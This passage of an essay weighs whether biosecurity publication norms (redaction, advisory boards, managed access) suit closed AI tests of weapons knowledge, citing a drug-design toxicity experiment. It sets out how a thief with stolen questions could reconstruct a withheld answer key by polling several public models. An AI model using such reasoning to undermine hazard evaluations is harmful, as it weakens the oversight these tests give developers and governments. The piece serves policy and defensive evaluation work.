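An experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, is a closer parallel to a hazard evaluation. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's software designed new molecules and normally steered away from toxic ones. Researchers there made the software seek toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

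Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They gave the number of molecules and the time it took but withheld details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that a Swiss government laboratory approved the text before they submitted it. The editor and reviewers then cut more, and publication took five months.

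Even after these cuts, readers could learn the main finding without seeing any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software, and that this did not depend on whether any particular molecule was really toxic.

They could not judge how serious the danger was, though. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that weapons programmes have repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. She thinks regulation would be premature without evidence that the software makes weapons easier to develop. The team had good reason not to provide that evidence, since doing so would have meant narrowing down the list or making something on it.

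The team also publicised an idea its members had not thought of before the invitation. The paper led to a White House briefing and worldwide press coverage, and Ekins has since asked whether it should have happened.

Test makers can publish in much the same way. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, publishes all its prompts except the one on evading the checks on DNA orders. The paper argues that the published tasks cover abilities already described in public, and that developers and governments need the results.

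### Treating expert help as dual-use

SecureBio, which helped make the Virology Capabilities Test, argues that people should treat a model's ability to give expert virology advice the way biologists treat dual-use research, with extra oversight but with access for legitimate researchers. Public models would withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for mass harm.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes a possible system in which new users would get a model with filters, and scientists could have the filters removed after the company checked who they were and what they were working on.

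This rule covers who may use a dangerous ability, so it doesn't settle how much testers should publish. But it affects that decision, because keeping an answer secret does less good if anyone can get it from a model.

### How a test differs from a virology paper

Many readers of the bird flu papers wanted the methods as well as the results. The result of an AI test is easier to separate from the dangerous details. A government can learn much of what it needs to know from "The model scored 61% and the experts 31%", which contains no virology. Someone still has to confirm that the questions are good, but readers don't have to do this themselves.

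Far fewer people therefore need the details. The bird flu methods were for laboratories on several continents, while a test's questions might go to a few developers, government institutes and auditors. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4% with four recipients and about 33% with 40 (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

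Authors' motives also differ between the two fields. A virologist's career benefits from a striking result published in full, so the bird flu teams had something to lose when they agreed to cut their papers. A company that tests its own model benefits from a reassuring result, and leaving out details may save it from awkward questions. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, companies also often decide what outside testers may examine. Rules borrowed from biology, which mainly stop authors from publishing too much, would therefore also have to stop them from publishing too little when applied to AI tests.

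Waiting for a defence before publishing is useful if the company can add filters to the model. AI Frontiers warns that this can take months, because the company has to decide what the model should refuse, collect examples, train the filters and test them. It recommends that companies start before a test shows that they need to. Briefly delaying publication of an exact weakness makes sense during this work, but withholding the overall score is harder to justify, since customers are already using the model. For an open-weight model, the defence has to come from elsewhere and could take years.

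### When public models know the answers

A secret in biology may lose its value when another laboratory makes the same discovery. A test's secrets can also lose their value as the models it measures improve. For example, the secrets in a closed test of 100 four-option questions about the bakery's prize rye loaf could lose value this way if most public models now get about 90 of the questions right.

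Someone who has stolen the questions but not the answer key can ask two of these models. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on about 81 of 100 questions (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and they will pick the same wrong answer on less than one (0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 in 100). The thief can therefore trust nearly every answer the models agree on, which leaves about 19 questions to settle. Real models learn from similar texts and share some mistakes, so the thief would do a little worse.

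The answer key adds almost nothing to what he already has for the 81 questions. It is still useful for the rest, which are probably the hardest. As Lewis and colleagues argued about biology, the piece of information that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish.

The choice of test questions can itself be informative, because the full list shows a beginner in advance where experts expect him to fail. Without such a list, a beginner at baking can ask a model why his loaf is gummy only after he has baked it and noticed the problem. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with good models often went wrong without realising it, which suggests that knowing what to ask is a large part of the difficulty.

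| Part of the test | What public models already provide | Hazard left |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on which models agree | Almost everything | Small |
| Answers to the hardest questions | Unreliable guesses | Largely unchanged |
| The experts' choice of questions | Unknown until someone checks | Probably large |
| Scores of the public models | – | Small, since most do equally well |

The test's owner could measure how much of the last secret, the list of questions, is still secret. It could privately ask several public models, with their safeguards off, to list everything likely to go wrong with a rye loaf, then count how many of the 100 questions they anticipated. The list would no longer be much of a secret if they anticipated 85, but it would still deserve protection if they anticipated 20, even though the models can answer nearly every question on it.

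The owner could release a random sample of 30 questions with their answers and keep the other 70 private. Releasing only the answers would not help, because nobody can check an answer without its question. If outside bakers found no mistakes in the sample, readers could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of all the answers were wrong. But the sample would reveal part of the experts' list, so the experts should first confirm that none of the 30 questions is dangerous on its own. If they have to replace any, the sample is no longer random and is weaker evidence about the unreleased questions. The released questions also could not be used to test later models, which might have learned them.

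Real closed tests have not reached this point. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Reflection AI's open-weight model Beam got 61% of the questions right, about twice the experts' 31%. An attacker using Beam wouldn't know which 39% of its answers were wrong, so the answer key would still help a great deal.

### Six precedents

| Precedent | Verdict | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Review before work starts | Carries over | – |
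| Advisory board | Carries over with changes | Sets rules in advance |
| Redaction at publication | Carries over with changes | An outsider compares both versions |
| Need-to-know channel | Carries over | – |
| Managed access through an independent body | Carries over with changes | The body runs the test and keeps the files |
| Expiry dates for secrecy | Fails | Events trigger a review instead |

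**Review before work starts** suits tests even better than it suits experiments, because people who write a weapons question know what they are writing, while the bird flu results surprised many virologists. The question writers can decide whether to write it, and who will see it, before a dangerous document exists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biology before the research begins and throughout it, and Ekins now wants the same for research like his own.

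The review doesn't have to take long. In the framework Atanda and colleagues developed at RAND, researchers fill in a form, usually in less than half an hour, before they submit a proposal. They complete a longer one within eight weeks of starting and repeat both at the end. For an AI test, the later reviews would cover the transcripts, since nobody can be sure in advance what a model will write.

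The RAND framework then uses scores for likelihood and impact to choose between four outcomes: publish normally, publish without the methods or sensitive data, share only with selected readers, or don't do the work. The framework warns that this method is least reliable for unlikely disasters, because the same likelihood score can cover risks of 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference. Tests of AI models' weapons knowledge deal with this kind of risk, so the test owners should estimate the probability directly where they can.

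**An advisory board** would be too slow to judge every report. The bird flu board took more than five weeks to review two papers, and companies often release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. A board could instead decide in advance which kinds of detail are hazardous and what every report must include, and then hear disputes. It would need to be independent of the developers, much as the bird flu board needed more independence from the agency that funded the research.

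A neutral board would also need regular work. Atanda and colleagues cite an argument that the NSABB was supposed to advise on difficult experiments whenever scientists needed it, but that scientists and officials rarely asked, and that it stopped offering this help after the bird flu dispute. In RAND's own framework, outside reviewers can advise on difficult cases, but the organisation makes every decision. That may be enough for a research institute, but not for a company with a launch date. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests one useful job for a neutral board, which is choosing who gets early access to a model. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access to the next model after an unflattering report.

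**Redaction** hides the dangerous parts of a test while taking little away from the result, as the drug-design paper and *ABC-Bench* both show. It is less trustworthy in AI testing than it was in biology because the company making the cuts often benefits from them. Someone outside the company should read the full report and state publicly whether the cuts change its conclusions, as METR has done for Anthropic.

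**A need-to-know channel** is easier to set up for a test than it was for the bird flu methods, because a test has fewer recipients and its owner can identify most of them before writing the test. Pannu and colleagues recommend a private, secure system for developers to share their biology tests with each other and with governments.

For GPT-2, OpenAI had to negotiate at length with its partners, even though there were only four. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting people once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. A single careless member can also compromise a channel. One of RAND's experts warned that it is very hard to control what happens to information after a government receives it, even when it is shared on a need-to-know basis.

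**Managed access** needs a bigger change. IBBIS, the nonprofit that holds Microsoft's data on DNA screening, sends files to approved scientists. A body that holds tests of weapons knowledge should avoid sending files where possible, because it can't get them back. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that health researchers already use for patient records. Approved scientists send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that have passed a check can leave. The same arrangement would let a statistician look for guessable answers in a closed test without taking a copy.

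The body would also have to run models, including some that developers will not hand over. It could test open-weight models on its own machines and the rest on sealed hardware. It would also need money for new questions, and if that money came from the developers, they should not be able to withdraw it because of a bad result.

**Expiry dates** suit commercial secrets but not dangerous knowledge, which does not become safer just because time has passed. It is better to reconsider restrictions in response to events. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, would restrict some new data on pathogens but lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, when doctors and scientists need the data most. The owner of a test could promise a review whenever a downloadable model scores above 90%, or when a new vaccine or better screening makes an attack harder.

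### Is the model the real danger?

The best argument against borrowing life-science rules is that they control documents, while the danger now comes from models. Redaction can remove dangerous details from a paper, but a model can write a new answer for everyone who asks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI makes the problem of dual-use research "fundamentally asymmetric". AI systems that do science can produce new knowledge quickly, and people may have no way to stop dangerous findings from spreading. On this view, carefully guarding 100 test questions does little to contain dangerous knowledge while the model itself is answering users' questions.

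The biologists' record strengthens the argument. They published both bird flu papers in full, and the best-known sequence they withheld became public within about a year. Companies could also use respected rules from biology to make ordinary commercial secrecy look responsible.

No publishing rule will make a dangerous model safe, and money spent on protecting a test can't be spent on filters or DNA screening. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) draws lessons from biosecurity but notes that many AI safety practices do not yet fit AI systems that do scientific work. Rules for these systems will have to cover their actions as well as what people publish about them.

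But someone still has to test the models, and every test produces questions, answers and transcripts that its owner must publish or protect. The comparison with biology needs only to help with that decision. The failures in biology had identifiable causes, including late review, a large number of readers and export licences that had not been prepared in advance, and the owner of a test can avoid most of these causes. The worry about commercial secrecy is a good reason to have outsiders compare the redacted reports with the full ones, a check that most journals' readers never had.

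The objection becomes stronger as public models improve. If anyone can download a model that can identify the right questions and answer them, the test itself poses little hazard. The owner's only good reason to keep it closed would then be to prevent the next model from being trained on the answers.
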